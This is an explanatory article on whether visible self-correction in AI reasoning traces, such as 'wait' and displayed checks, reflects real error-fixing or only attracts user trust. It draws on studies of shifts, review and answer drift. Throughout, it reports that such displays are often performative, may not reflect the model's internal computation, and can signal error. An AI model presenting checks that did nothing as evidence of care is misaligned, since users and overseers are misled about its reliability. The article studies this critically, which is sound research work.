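# Does visible self-correction in AI reasoning earn users' trust or only attract it?

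## What is visible self-correction, and what would it take for it to earn trust?

Visible self-correction is text in which an AI model appears to doubt, check, retract or repair its own work. It is most familiar from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Many traces contain phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" and "let me double-check", and a reader may well take them for signs of care, as they often would be in a person.

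An invented example contains the main forms. A coat costs $150. The shop takes 20% off and then adds 10% sales tax. What does the customer pay? A model's trace might run like this:

> The discount is 20% of 150, which is 35, so the sale price is 115. Wait, that's wrong. 20% of 150 is 30, so the sale price is 120. Tax is 10% of 120, which is 12, and the total is 132. Let me check: 120 × 1.1 = 132. Good. Wait. The question asks what the customer pays in total. So the answer is $132.

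The change from 35 to 30 is a repair. Without it, the total would have been $126.50. The multiplication by 1.1 is a confirmatory check, which is a displayed check that ends by repeating the answer already reached. It could have exposed a mistake in the tax but not in the discount, because it starts from 120. The last "wait" is empty because nothing after it tests or changes anything. Traces also contain backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point or tries another method. Here that might mean dropping the two-step route and multiplying 150 by 0.88. All of this is intrinsic self-correction, because no tool result, test or user objection prompted it.

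Those labels describe the text, not whether a passage affected the final answer. Self-correction is "working" if it has a causal effect on that answer and "performative" if it has little or none, though "performative" doesn't imply intent to deceive. The repair in the coat trace looks like the working kind and probably is, but we can't be sure from the text alone, because the model's internal computation might have led to 132 anyway. To find out, someone would have to intervene, for instance by deleting the repair and letting the model continue from there.

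### How training produces the display

In 2022, researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems when the prompt contained worked reasoning or just asked the model to "think step by step". Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, generate step-by-step text without being asked to, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

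The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Earlier chatbots learned largely from a reward model, a second network that scores replies by how much people would like them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the newer method as replacing this model with a function that checks whether the answer is correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure as generating several attempts, evaluating them with an external signal, and raising the probability of the reasoning that succeeded. The signal can come from an answer key, a compiler, a unit test or a proof checker. For the coat problem, a model might produce sixteen attempts, of which eleven end in 132 and score 1, while the other five score 0. Training then makes text like the eleven correct attempts more likely.

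*DARL* (2026) writes the model's output as o = z ⊕ y, a stretch of reasoning z followed by a final answer y. The rule-based verifier scores only y, as 0 or 1. So if a successful attempt contains a real repair, an idle check and a stray "wait", the basic scheme reinforces all three. Over many problems, a habit that helps should appear more often in successful attempts and be reinforced most, but a habit that makes no difference isn't penalized and can survive. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states this limit in its title. The training prompt printed in that paper asks for reasoning first and an answer second, and doesn't mention checking.

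Self-correction nevertheless appears. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the reasoning patterns that such training strengthens as arising spontaneously, and DeepSeek's developers reported an "aha moment" of this kind in R1-Zero, a forerunner of their R1 model trained by reinforcement learning alone. This doesn't guarantee that the text matches what the model is doing internally. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning even gives models an incentive to write faithful traces, putting the chances at "not very high".

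### What users see

Few users of the leading commercial models see a raw trace. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns one. Programmers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and on Claude 5 and later models the summary is off by default. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models replaced it with a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). OpenAI also withholds the raw text and returns a summary only on request, according to its *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5. Google likewise returns only "thought summaries" of Gemini's reasoning, and only on request. By contrast, developers of open-weight models publish the model itself for anyone to run. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought alongside the answer.

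These guides cover programming interfaces, and the consumer apps have their own layouts. ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down that the user can open or ignore (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Too Much?*). Anthropic is testing a setting that hides the reasoning but shows short progress updates between an agent's actions. The sample update in its guide begins with the word "Confirmed", so a user could read that a check took place without seeing any of it.

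A "wait" in a commercial product may therefore have passed through a second model that summarises the reasoning. That model could drop an empty hesitation or reduce two pages of failed attempts to a clause, and the reader could not tell. The style of the summaries also varies. Anthropic's sample summary, for a greatest common divisor problem, is a few lines of bare arithmetic, while OpenAI's, for a question about the capital of France, is a first-person paragraph about keeping the reply brief.

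By contrast, most experiments on self-correction use open-weight models, because outsiders can read and edit their full traces. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative findings, especially those on smaller open models, may not apply to the newest commercial models.

### Prediction, causation and belief

Three questions about visible self-correction are easily confused: whether it predicts a right answer, whether it helps cause one, and whether it changes what users believe or do.

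Visible self-correction can help a model reach right answers without being a sign that a given answer is right. Suppose a model writes "wait" mostly on hard problems. Its corrections may fix some answers that would otherwise have been wrong, but hard problems still go wrong more often than easy ones, so the word "wait" can predict error. A model might also add a routine check to problems it has already solved easily, in which case the check would accompany right answers without helping to produce them.

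Users' judgments of visible self-correction are independent of both. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report that traces made people accept more of a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries raised trust without improving performance. Neither experiment isolated self-correction from the rest of the trace.

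### Earned and attracted trust

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its answer. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) makes the same distinction. The two usually occur together, but a student with ten minutes left before a deadline may distrust a chatbot and copy its answer anyway. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", a particular thing the user counts on the model to do. A model is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. For the coat problem, the contract is getting the sum right.

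Trusting a system more than it deserves leads to over-reliance, and trusting it less than it deserves leads to under-reliance. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses the term "calibrated trust" for trust that matches the system's trustworthiness. The corresponding standard for behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones.

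A display of self-correction earns trust when the extra trust it brings matches extra reliability. It only attracts trust when trust rises without that.

Jacovi and colleagues offer a related test based on what causes the trust. Their example is a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, because a well-funded project can afford both. But if users trust a model because of its interface, making the model worse wouldn't change their trust, so that trust is unwarranted. The researchers propose measuring trust, changing the model's real ability (for example, by handicapping it or swapping in an oracle), and measuring trust again. The same experiment would work for trust caused by a visible "wait".

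Unwarranted trust can be harmless for a while. Someone who trusts an excellent model because they like its interface will not be let down. A person deciding whether to accept one answer today only needs their trust to match the model's reliability, for whatever reason it does. The causal test bears on whether trust will still match reliability in the next version of the model.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that people trust a system more when its visible reasoning fits their idea of how such reasoning should go, much as they trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Going back over one's work fits nearly everyone's idea of careful reasoning, so visible self-correction should attract trust. But the argument requires that the user has understood the model's true reasoning process, which a trace or summary may not report.

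Liao and Sundar add that users who lack the time, skill or motivation to assess a system closely fall back on rules of thumb, such as assuming that a system that explains itself is capable. Users might similarly assume that a system that double-checks its work is careful. Liao and Sundar hold that a cue deserves trust if its creator uses it truthfully, if it reflects some real quality of the model, and if it leads users to well-calibrated judgements. The first condition is hard to apply to a "wait" that emerged from training, because it concerns a creator's intentions and nobody decided to put that word there. The other two conditions can be applied without this difficulty.

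### Diagnosticity

How much should a display move a reader's confidence? The answer depends on its diagnosticity, which is how strongly it separates right answers from wrong ones:

diagnosticity = P(display given right) / P(display given wrong)

A ratio above 1 means visible self-correction is more common among right answers than wrong ones, so it should raise confidence. A ratio of 1 means it gives no information about whether an answer is right, and a ratio below 1 means it should lower confidence.

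A hypothetical model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It visibly corrects itself in 40 of its answers, and 24 of those are right. Of the other 60, 46 are right.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction shown | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| None shown | 46 | 14 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Visible self-correction appears in 24 of the 70 right answers (about 34%) and 16 of the 30 wrong ones (about 53%), a ratio of roughly 0.64. A reader who knows only the model's overall record starts with odds of 70 to 30 that an answer is right. Multiplying those odds by 0.64 gives 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance, which matches the table, where 24 of the 40 answers with self-correction are right. An answer without self-correction has a 77% chance of being right. Visible self-correction should therefore lower the reader's confidence by ten points, and its absence should raise that confidence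 by nearly seven.

A regular user can easily miss this. Most of the self-corrected answers are right, so the user will remember many cases where the model corrected itself and then got the answer. Those cases need to be compared with the 60 answers without self-correction, which are less memorable. A user who accepted all 40 self-corrected answers because the corrections looked diligent would accept 16 wrong ones.

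The ratio doesn't show whether self-correction makes answers more or less accurate. Suppose ten of the 24 right answers would have been wrong without self-correction, and that it never spoiled a right one. Then self-correction raised the model's total from 60 correct answers to 70, even though an answer that shows self-correction is still less likely than average to be right.

Whether visible self-correction justifies trust therefore depends on what is being compared. A person choosing between a reasoning model and an older chatbot may be justified in preferring the one that goes back over its work, because reasoning models are generally more accurate on hard problems. But when deciding which of that model's answers to double-check, the same person should, on these invented numbers, start with the ones that contain "wait". Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that trust in a model's correctness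 depends less on its average performance than on whether the user can see the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

How much this matters also depends on the model's overall accuracy. With the same ratio of 0.64, a model that is right 95% of the time would be right about 92% of the time when it shows self-correction. Self-correction would be just as valid a warning sign as in a less accurate model, but far fewer of the answers that show it would be wrong.

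### Cheap and costly signals

Signalling theory, which both economists and biologists use, explains when a display is likely to be informative. A signal stays reliable if sending it requires more resources than a lower-quality sender could spare. Liao and Sundar apply this idea to AI products and recommend that companies favour "expensive" evidence of trustworthiness, such as outside audits, because it is harder to fake.

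Tailoring a cover letter to a job used to take effort, so a tailored letter gave employers some evidence about the applicant. In April 2023 the freelancing site Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a tool that wrote a tailored letter at one click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million applications from before and after the launch. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer got in touch fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. Employers gave more weight instead to workers' records on the site. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulated an extreme case in the same market, where written applications had no value as a signal. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least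 able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring over the months they observed.

"Wait, that's wrong" has a somewhat similar history. A person who says it is usually a little embarrassed, and must have noticed the mistake to say it at the right moment. A model can generate the words for the price of a few tokens, the word fragments by which companies bill for text. A long recheck costs more, and Anthropic charges for thinking tokens even when it hides them. But the price is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't help readers tell good answers from bad ones. As with the letters, readers who can't tell a real correction from an empty one have reason to discount both.

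The comparison is limited because freelancers send letters to get the job, while a model trained only on correct answers gets no reward for looking careful. Training on human ratings could reward it, if raters prefer replies that sound as though somebody checked them. Even a sign that takes little effort to produce can be reliable, as a kettle's whistle almost always means the water is boiling. Similarly, "wait" is informative if a model writes it mainly when its computation has turned up a conflict, which has to be measured for each model.

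## Are answers that contain self-correction more likely to be right?

In most models tested, answers that follow visible self-correction are wrong more often than the same model's other answers. This is partly because hard questions prompt more self-correction, but a smaller gap tends to remain when researchers compare attempts at the same question. Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models released in 2025 or earlier, and a few results suggest the opposite.

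### Models, questions and attempts

The answer depends on whether one compares models, questions, or attempts at a single question. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compares 12 open-weight models, using about 84,000 traces on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted the steps in which each model backtracked. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% right and backtracked less than most. But the least accurate, Gemma-3-12B (49%), backtracked least, and QwQ-32B, hardly better at 51%, backtracked most. Across all 12, the rank correlation between accuracy and backtracking is close to zero. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because the models also differ in size, training data and writing style.

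Difficulty distorts comparisons between questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 tended to write longer traces for questions that fewer people had answered correctly. The rank correlation between human accuracy and trace length was −0.54 for "garden path" sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first reading ("The old man the boats"), and −0.60 for ordinary ones. A longer trace has more room for self-correction, so difficulty alone could make "wait" more common in wrong answers. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a classifier reading a model's internal state could predict after only a few tokens of reasoning whether the answer would be right. By then the model has had little chance to write a mistake or correct one.

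Researchers compare attempts at the same question to remove the effect of difficulty, which can hide a pattern in the raw data. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed how long people spent on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles about patterns in grids. People who solved a given puzzle had spent roughly a quarter longer on it than people who failed. Across puzzles, however, longer times went with more failures, because people solved the easy puzzles quickly. These two patterns nearly cancelled out in the raw data, so successful and failed attempts seemed to take about the same time.

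A user who can't tell how hard a question is can treat self-correction as a hint that it is hard, so the relevant comparison for them is the raw gap in accuracy between answers with and without self-correction. An expert who already knows that the question is hard learns only from the gap that remains when comparing answers to the same question.

### A study of a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, carried out the largest test so far, prompted by the "aha moment" that DeepSeek's developers had reported in R1-Zero. They trained three small models by reinforcement learning: two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The smallest worked on 500 maths problems, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides cars around a crowded grid to let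 one of them out. It did so in separate training runs, one for each task. The two larger models did only maths.

Every 50 training steps, the researchers ran the current version of the model on each problem eight times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). This produced 723,200 traces from the smallest model and 320,000 from the other two. They also ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 without training them further.

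The researchers counted a reasoning trace as containing a "shift" only if it met two conditions. It had to contain a phrase from a long list, such as "wait", "scratch that" or "this fails because". GPT-4o also had to judge that the model had materially changed its plan, for instance by rejecting a hypothesis, switching method or resolving a contradiction. Doubtful cases counted as no shift.

A shift in this sense is much narrower than visible self-correction. It excludes confirmatory checks and empty "waits". The researchers also told their human annotators to ignore small arithmetic fixes, so the model's change from 35 to 30 in the coat problem probably wouldn't have counted either. Backtracking is the closest match among the forms described earlier.

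Shifts were rare, appearing in 6.31% of the traces overall. In maths, traces that contained one were much less accurate in every model:

| Model (maths only) | Traces with a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

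For the smallest model, these figures imply that a shift appeared in about 1.2% of right answers and 3.3% of wrong ones. The diagnosticity is therefore about 0.35, so seeing a shift should cut a reader's confidence that the answer is right from 32% to 14%. Seeing no shift should raise that confidence by only half a percentage point. A reader who double-checked every answer that contained a shift would miss about 97% of the errors.

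### Holding the problem fixed

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then estimated how much less accurate shifted traces were when the problem was the same. For the smallest model in maths, the gap fell from 18.4 percentage points to 8.3. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 37.9 points to 8.3, and for Llama from 17.6 to 5.3. So more than half of the raw gap came from the problems themselves, and in Qwen2.5-7B nearly four-fifths of it did. The models tended to change course on problems that they usually got wrong anyway.

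The remaining gap was statistically clear, but the evidence supports its direction better than any particular size. When the researchers analysed the smallest model at one temperature at a time, the same-problem gap was 6.2 points at the highest temperature, 1.1 at the next, and under half a point at the two lowest. Oddly, the combined estimate of 8.3 exceeds all four. Low temperatures are also a poor test, because a model that chooses its words with little randomness writes nearly the same trace each time, which leaves few differing attempts to compare.

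Comparing attempts at the same problem does not show that shifts cause errors either, although d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro call them "generally harmful to accuracy", because some attempts are already going worse than others before any shift. Imagine 100 attempts at the same problem. In 70 the model makes no mistake and gets the answer right. In the other 30 it makes a mistake. It changes course in 15 of those, which leads to the right answer in five, and carries on in the other 15, which all fail. Only 33% of the attempts with a shift are right, against 82% of those without. Yet no shift did any harm, and five right answers depended on one. The smallest model's maths accuracy rose when the researchers prompted it to reconsider and answer again, which is consistent with this possibility.

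### The pooled figure

The most striking numbers in the study combine all three tasks. Across the smallest model's 723,200 traces, 2.57% of those with a shift ended in a right answer, against 16.44% of those without. These figures make shifts look almost hopeless, but they owe a great deal to the Rush Hour puzzles:

| Task (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Traces | With a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without |
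|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 320,000 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Crosswords | 83,200 | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All three | 723,200 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 16.4% |
| Without Rush Hour | 403,200 | 2.4% | 15.0% | 27.9% |

The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, whether or not it changed course. But it changed course on them far more often than on the other tasks, so they supply about 45,800 of the 55,300 shifted traces (83%) and only 41% of the traces without a shift. Pooling the tasks therefore fills the shifted group with puzzles that the model almost always failed anyway. Without Rush Hour, about 15% of shifted traces are right, against 28% of the rest. The gap is still large, but the ratio is about one to two rather than one to six. Difficulty confounds this comparison as it did the earlier one, except that here it varies between whole tasks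 rather than single questions.

Crosswords are the exception in this study. Shifted traces were right 20.1% of the time, against 9.6% for the others. A cryptic clue states the length of its answer, which gives the solver something definite to check against and might make a change of course more productive. But when the researchers held the clue fixed, the advantage shrank to 3.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The raw advantage also appeared only at the three lower temperatures, and shifted traces did worse at the highest. Among larger models, GPT-4o's shifted crossword traces were less accurate than its other traces at all five temperatures tested, and DeepSeek-R1's were less accurate at four.

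### How far the result carries

The trained models were small, and Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only about a third of the maths problems. GPT-4o and R1 were included to cover stronger models, but GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, and R1's results are hard to interpret because the paper's text and tables disagree. In the text, R1's shift rate in maths is between 0% and 0.25%, depending on temperature, and its accuracy figures are described as unstable because there were so few shifts. That would be too little data to draw a conclusion about R1. In the tables, the rate is about 5%, or roughly 200 shifted traces at each temperature, and only 17% to 25% of those traces were correct, compared with 53% to 56% of the rest. If the tables are right, a shift was a clear sign that R1's answer was more likely to be wrong, as it was for the other models. GPT-4o's rates also differ between the text and the tables,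 though by less.

The prompts may also have affected the results. The maths prompt set a hard limit of 750 tokens, but R1 normally writes much more. It was one of three models that averaged between about 3,800 and 4,800 tokens in the traces that Roytburg and colleagues collected. Some shifted traces may therefore have failed because the model started again and ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. The prompts also contained instructions to reconsider, which ordinary users rarely give. The maths prompt included an instruction to repeat the steps if the model spotted an error, and the crossword prompt supplied a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" for use when a check failed.

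Relying on an AI judge is a smaller worry. Six volunteers labelled 20 traces, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict on 18 of them. But 20 is a small sample, and pairs of volunteers agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so people also find it hard to say what counts as a change of plan. The size of the gap also depends on the detector. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted every maths trace that contained a listed phrase, whether or not the plan changed, the raw gap at the highest temperature was 4 points. When they used GPT-4o's verdicts, it was 14 points. In these small models, then, the phrases alone were a weaker warning sign than a real change of plan.

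### Reviewing and abandoning

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) covers the routine checking and second-guessing that the shift detector left out. It defines review broadly, as any passage in which the model reads, checks, restates, deletes or rewinds existing material without advancing the solution. Unlike shifts, which are rare, review took up 64% of the text in 30 long, hand-labelled traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

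It also covers stronger models. Feng and colleagues tested ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and two commercial models whose reasoning they could read, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Each model answered each of 300 competition maths questions and 198 graduate-level science questions 16 times. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled each passage of reasoning as progress or review, and its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time. The researchers then compared attempts at the same question, leaving out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong.

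In most of the models, attempts with a larger share of review were less likely to be right. The link was most consistent on harder maths questions and weaker in science. On easier maths questions, more review sometimes went with right answers in R1 and the smaller models derived from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's maths attempts were more likely to be right when they contained more review. But Claude was the weakest of the models at maths in a later part of the same study, so its result doesn't suggest that review works better in stronger models.

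The researchers also examined whether a model gave a reason for rechecking its work. The reason could be specific, such as a total that doesn't match, or vague, such as wanting to be safe. Readers would probably trust a check more if the reason were specific. But the share of review with a clear reason was not consistently related to accuracy across the ten models.

The share of its reasoning that the model abandoned was a better predictor. Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of steps and mark those that belonged to failed attempts. The "failed-step fraction" is the share of steps marked as failed, so a trace with five failed steps out of 20 scores 0.25. "Failed" means that the model gave up on that line of reasoning, so a trace can score zero and still end in a wrong answer. For the same question, a higher fraction went with lower accuracy in all ten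 models, in both maths and science. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checking went with right answers in maths while abandoned attempts went with wrong ones, so these two forms of self-correction shouldn't be treated as one signal.

To see whether this was useful in practice, the researchers generated 64 attempts at each problem and picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult contest problems, this raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over picking at random. Picking the attempt with the smallest share of review helped less. Feng and colleagues present this as evidence that failed steps cause errors, but the method could work even if failed steps only tended to accompany errors. On a separate set of maths problems, picking the Qwen attempts with the least review reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen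 those problems in training.

Their editing experiment is better evidence of causation. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B and found where a failed attempt began and ended. They cut each trace off at the end of that attempt and had the model continue from there eight times. Then they did the same with the failed attempt deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. This table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer:

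| Model and attempt edited | Failed attempt kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed attempt helped in all four cases, by 8 to 14 points. In three of them the summary helped almost as much, so the harm came mainly from leaving the full text in the models' context rather than from telling them that the approach had failed.

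This makes the abandoned work a cause of errors, but it does not show that backtracking causes them. Giving up on a bad approach may still be much better than persisting with it. The experiment also used only traces that had ended in wrong answers. In traces that end in correct answers, the model might sometimes use something from a failed attempt, so deleting that attempt might do harm.

### Hesitation words as predictors of error

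Several groups have tried to predict errors from wording alone, the kind of evidence an ordinary reader has. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) found that words expressing uncertainty were more informative than words expressing confidence, so errors were easier to predict than correct answers. Trace length was informative only on a maths test where accuracy was about 70%, and did not help on a much harder test where accuracy was about 9%.

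Wang found the same tendency with stricter controls. In H-ARC traces from open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, wrong answers came with more words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", even after adjusting for the puzzle, the model and the length of the trace. The difference was 0.43 per 1,000 characters, or about one extra hesitation word every 400 words. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the result compares different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. The pattern also depended on the task, since repetition was what distinguished wrong traces on a set of relational reasoning problems.

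Explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", may be more informative than hesitation. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found them 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in right ones across the models they tested. That ratio would put the diagnosticity at around a quarter. Most of the gap could reflect harder questions, since the comparison didn't hold the question fixed. When the researchers compared traces of similar length from one small model, Nemotron-4B, the wrong ones still contained more self-contradictions and more repeated calculations.

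A very different task produced similar results. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), models labelled transcripts of classroom talk and explained each label. Their explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words such as "might" and more phrases such as "I think" and "I realize". *TrigReason* (2026) describes a system that pairs a small model with a larger one and uses a list of hesitation phrases to detect when the small one is stuck.

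A real warning sign may still do little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured hedging in models' final answers, which users see even when the trace is hidden. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But only a quarter of the wrong answers were hedged, so someone relying on hedges would have missed the rest. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a reader using hedging to guess which was which would be correct 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hedging isn't self-correction, but rare shifts have the same limitation.

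"Wait" is an especially ambiguous word. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates its uses by whether they come before or after the point where the model's probability for its answer jumps. The word tends to introduce another possibility before the jump and a double-check or restatement after it. Both uses are common, and "wait" appears often in traces with right answers as well as those with wrong ones. Similarly, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that in three open-weight models, sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" were about as frequent after the model had settled on its answer as before. Counting "waits" therefore combines passages that serve different purposes.

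### When self-correction goes with right answers

The results in favour of self-correction have little in common. Besides the crosswords and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's maths, some evidence comes from programming, although it concerns the amount of reasoning rather than self-correction. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that one model succeeded much more often on hard coding tasks when it took more steps (rank correlation 0.79). The correlation was only 0.22 for OpenAI's o3-mini, and weak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

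The clearest sign that the relationship between self-correction and accuracy can change comes from Lee and colleagues, who retrained Nemotron-4B with a different reward. Their method rewards the parts of a trace that lead to a right provisional answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one, whereas standard training treats every part of a wrong trace as equally bad. If a model finds the right answer and then switches to a wrong one, the method rewards the first part and penalises the second.

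After this training, the model's correct traces contained an average of 0.92 contradictions that it identified and resolved, compared with 0.47 after standard training. The model also abandoned approaches less often, and its average accuracy on four sets of maths problems was slightly higher. So the amount of self-correction in a model's right answers depends partly on what its developers rewarded, and self-correction that is a warning sign in one model may be a weaker sign, or none, in another. Outsiders can't easily check this for the leading commercial models of late 2026, because the developers don't release the raw traces needed for the comparison.

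## How often does a displayed check change the answer?

On maths problems, open-weight reasoning models keep their existing answer after more than nine in ten of the checks they write, and the few changes raise accuracy by one to four percentage points. Agents that can run their own code gain far more from checking. But the share of checks that change an answer is a poor measure of their value, because a change can make the answer worse, and a check that changes nothing might still have caught a mistake if there had been one.

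### Four outcomes

A model that rechecks an answer can correct a wrong answer, spoil a right one, replace one wrong answer with another, or leave the answer unchanged. Only the first two outcomes affect accuracy, so the benefit of checking is the number of answers corrected minus the number spoiled.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right at the first attempt:

| Invented counts | Model A | Model B |
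|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong to right | 5 | 6 |
| Right to wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong to another wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Unchanged | 85 | 10 |
| Net gain | +1 | +5 |
| Right at the end | 71 | 75 |

Model A checks everything and looks more careful. It also changes more answers, 15 against ten. Yet Model B gains five times as much. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, write the same sum in terms of probabilities:

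final accuracy = first-answer accuracy + P(wrong → right) − P(right → wrong)

*REIN* (2026) reports counts for a model trained to reflect on a draft answer and to withhold answers it can't support. Reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%), a net gain of 60 answers out of 3,201 (1.9%). At these rates, a model whose drafts were right more than about 92% of the time would lose accuracy by reflecting, because it would spoil more drafts than it repaired.

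### Finding the answers inside a trace

To count these outcomes, researchers need every answer the model reached along the way. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a language model read each trace alongside the question and note every line that stated an answer or left only trivial arithmetic to reach one. A rule-based program then marked each candidate answer right or wrong, and the researchers compared each one with the next. Human reviewers checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted about 94%.

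In the coat trace, the first candidate is the total of 132, and every later candidate is also 132. This method would count the multiplication by 1.1 as a confirmation. It measures only checks on a finished answer, so it would miss the repair from 35 to 30, which the model made before reaching a total.

Lee and colleagues used a simpler method, searching for boxed results and phrases such as "the answer is". They call it "answer drift" when a trace reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one. They observe that models prone to drift often derive and confirm the right answer several times before abandoning it.

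Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model answer. This also finds changes that the model never writes down. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The rate varied widely by task. The answer almost never changed when the model had to choose a software tool, but it changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions. Because the comparison starts from the answer the model gave with no reasoning, the 32% includes changes made anywhere in the trace, not just at its checks.

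### After the first answer

Kang and colleagues tested eight open-weight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to 685 billion (DeepSeek-R1-0528). Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of maths problems. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next were confirmatory, a category that includes reaffirming a wrong answer. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

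Those percentages are per check, and a model may check one answer many times. On MATH500, the easiest set, Qwen3-8B stated nearly seven candidate answers per problem, or about six checks. Even if only 1% of those checks repaired an answer, there would be about six repairs per hundred problems. Accuracy before and after checking is easier to interpret. Averaged over the five sets, final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model, while the text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens.

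The averages hide large differences between problem sets. This table gives the percentage of wrong answers before and after checking for two of the models:

| Problem set | R1-0528, first | R1-0528, final | Qwen3-8B, first | Qwen3-8B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 7.8 | 2.6 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Olympiad Bench | 21.6 | 17.4 | 27.3 | 19.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
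| AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 13.8 | 32.1 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, two-thirds of the errors in the first answers were gone by the final answers. On AIME 2024, almost none were, and on AMC, R1-0528's final answers were slightly less accurate than its first answers.

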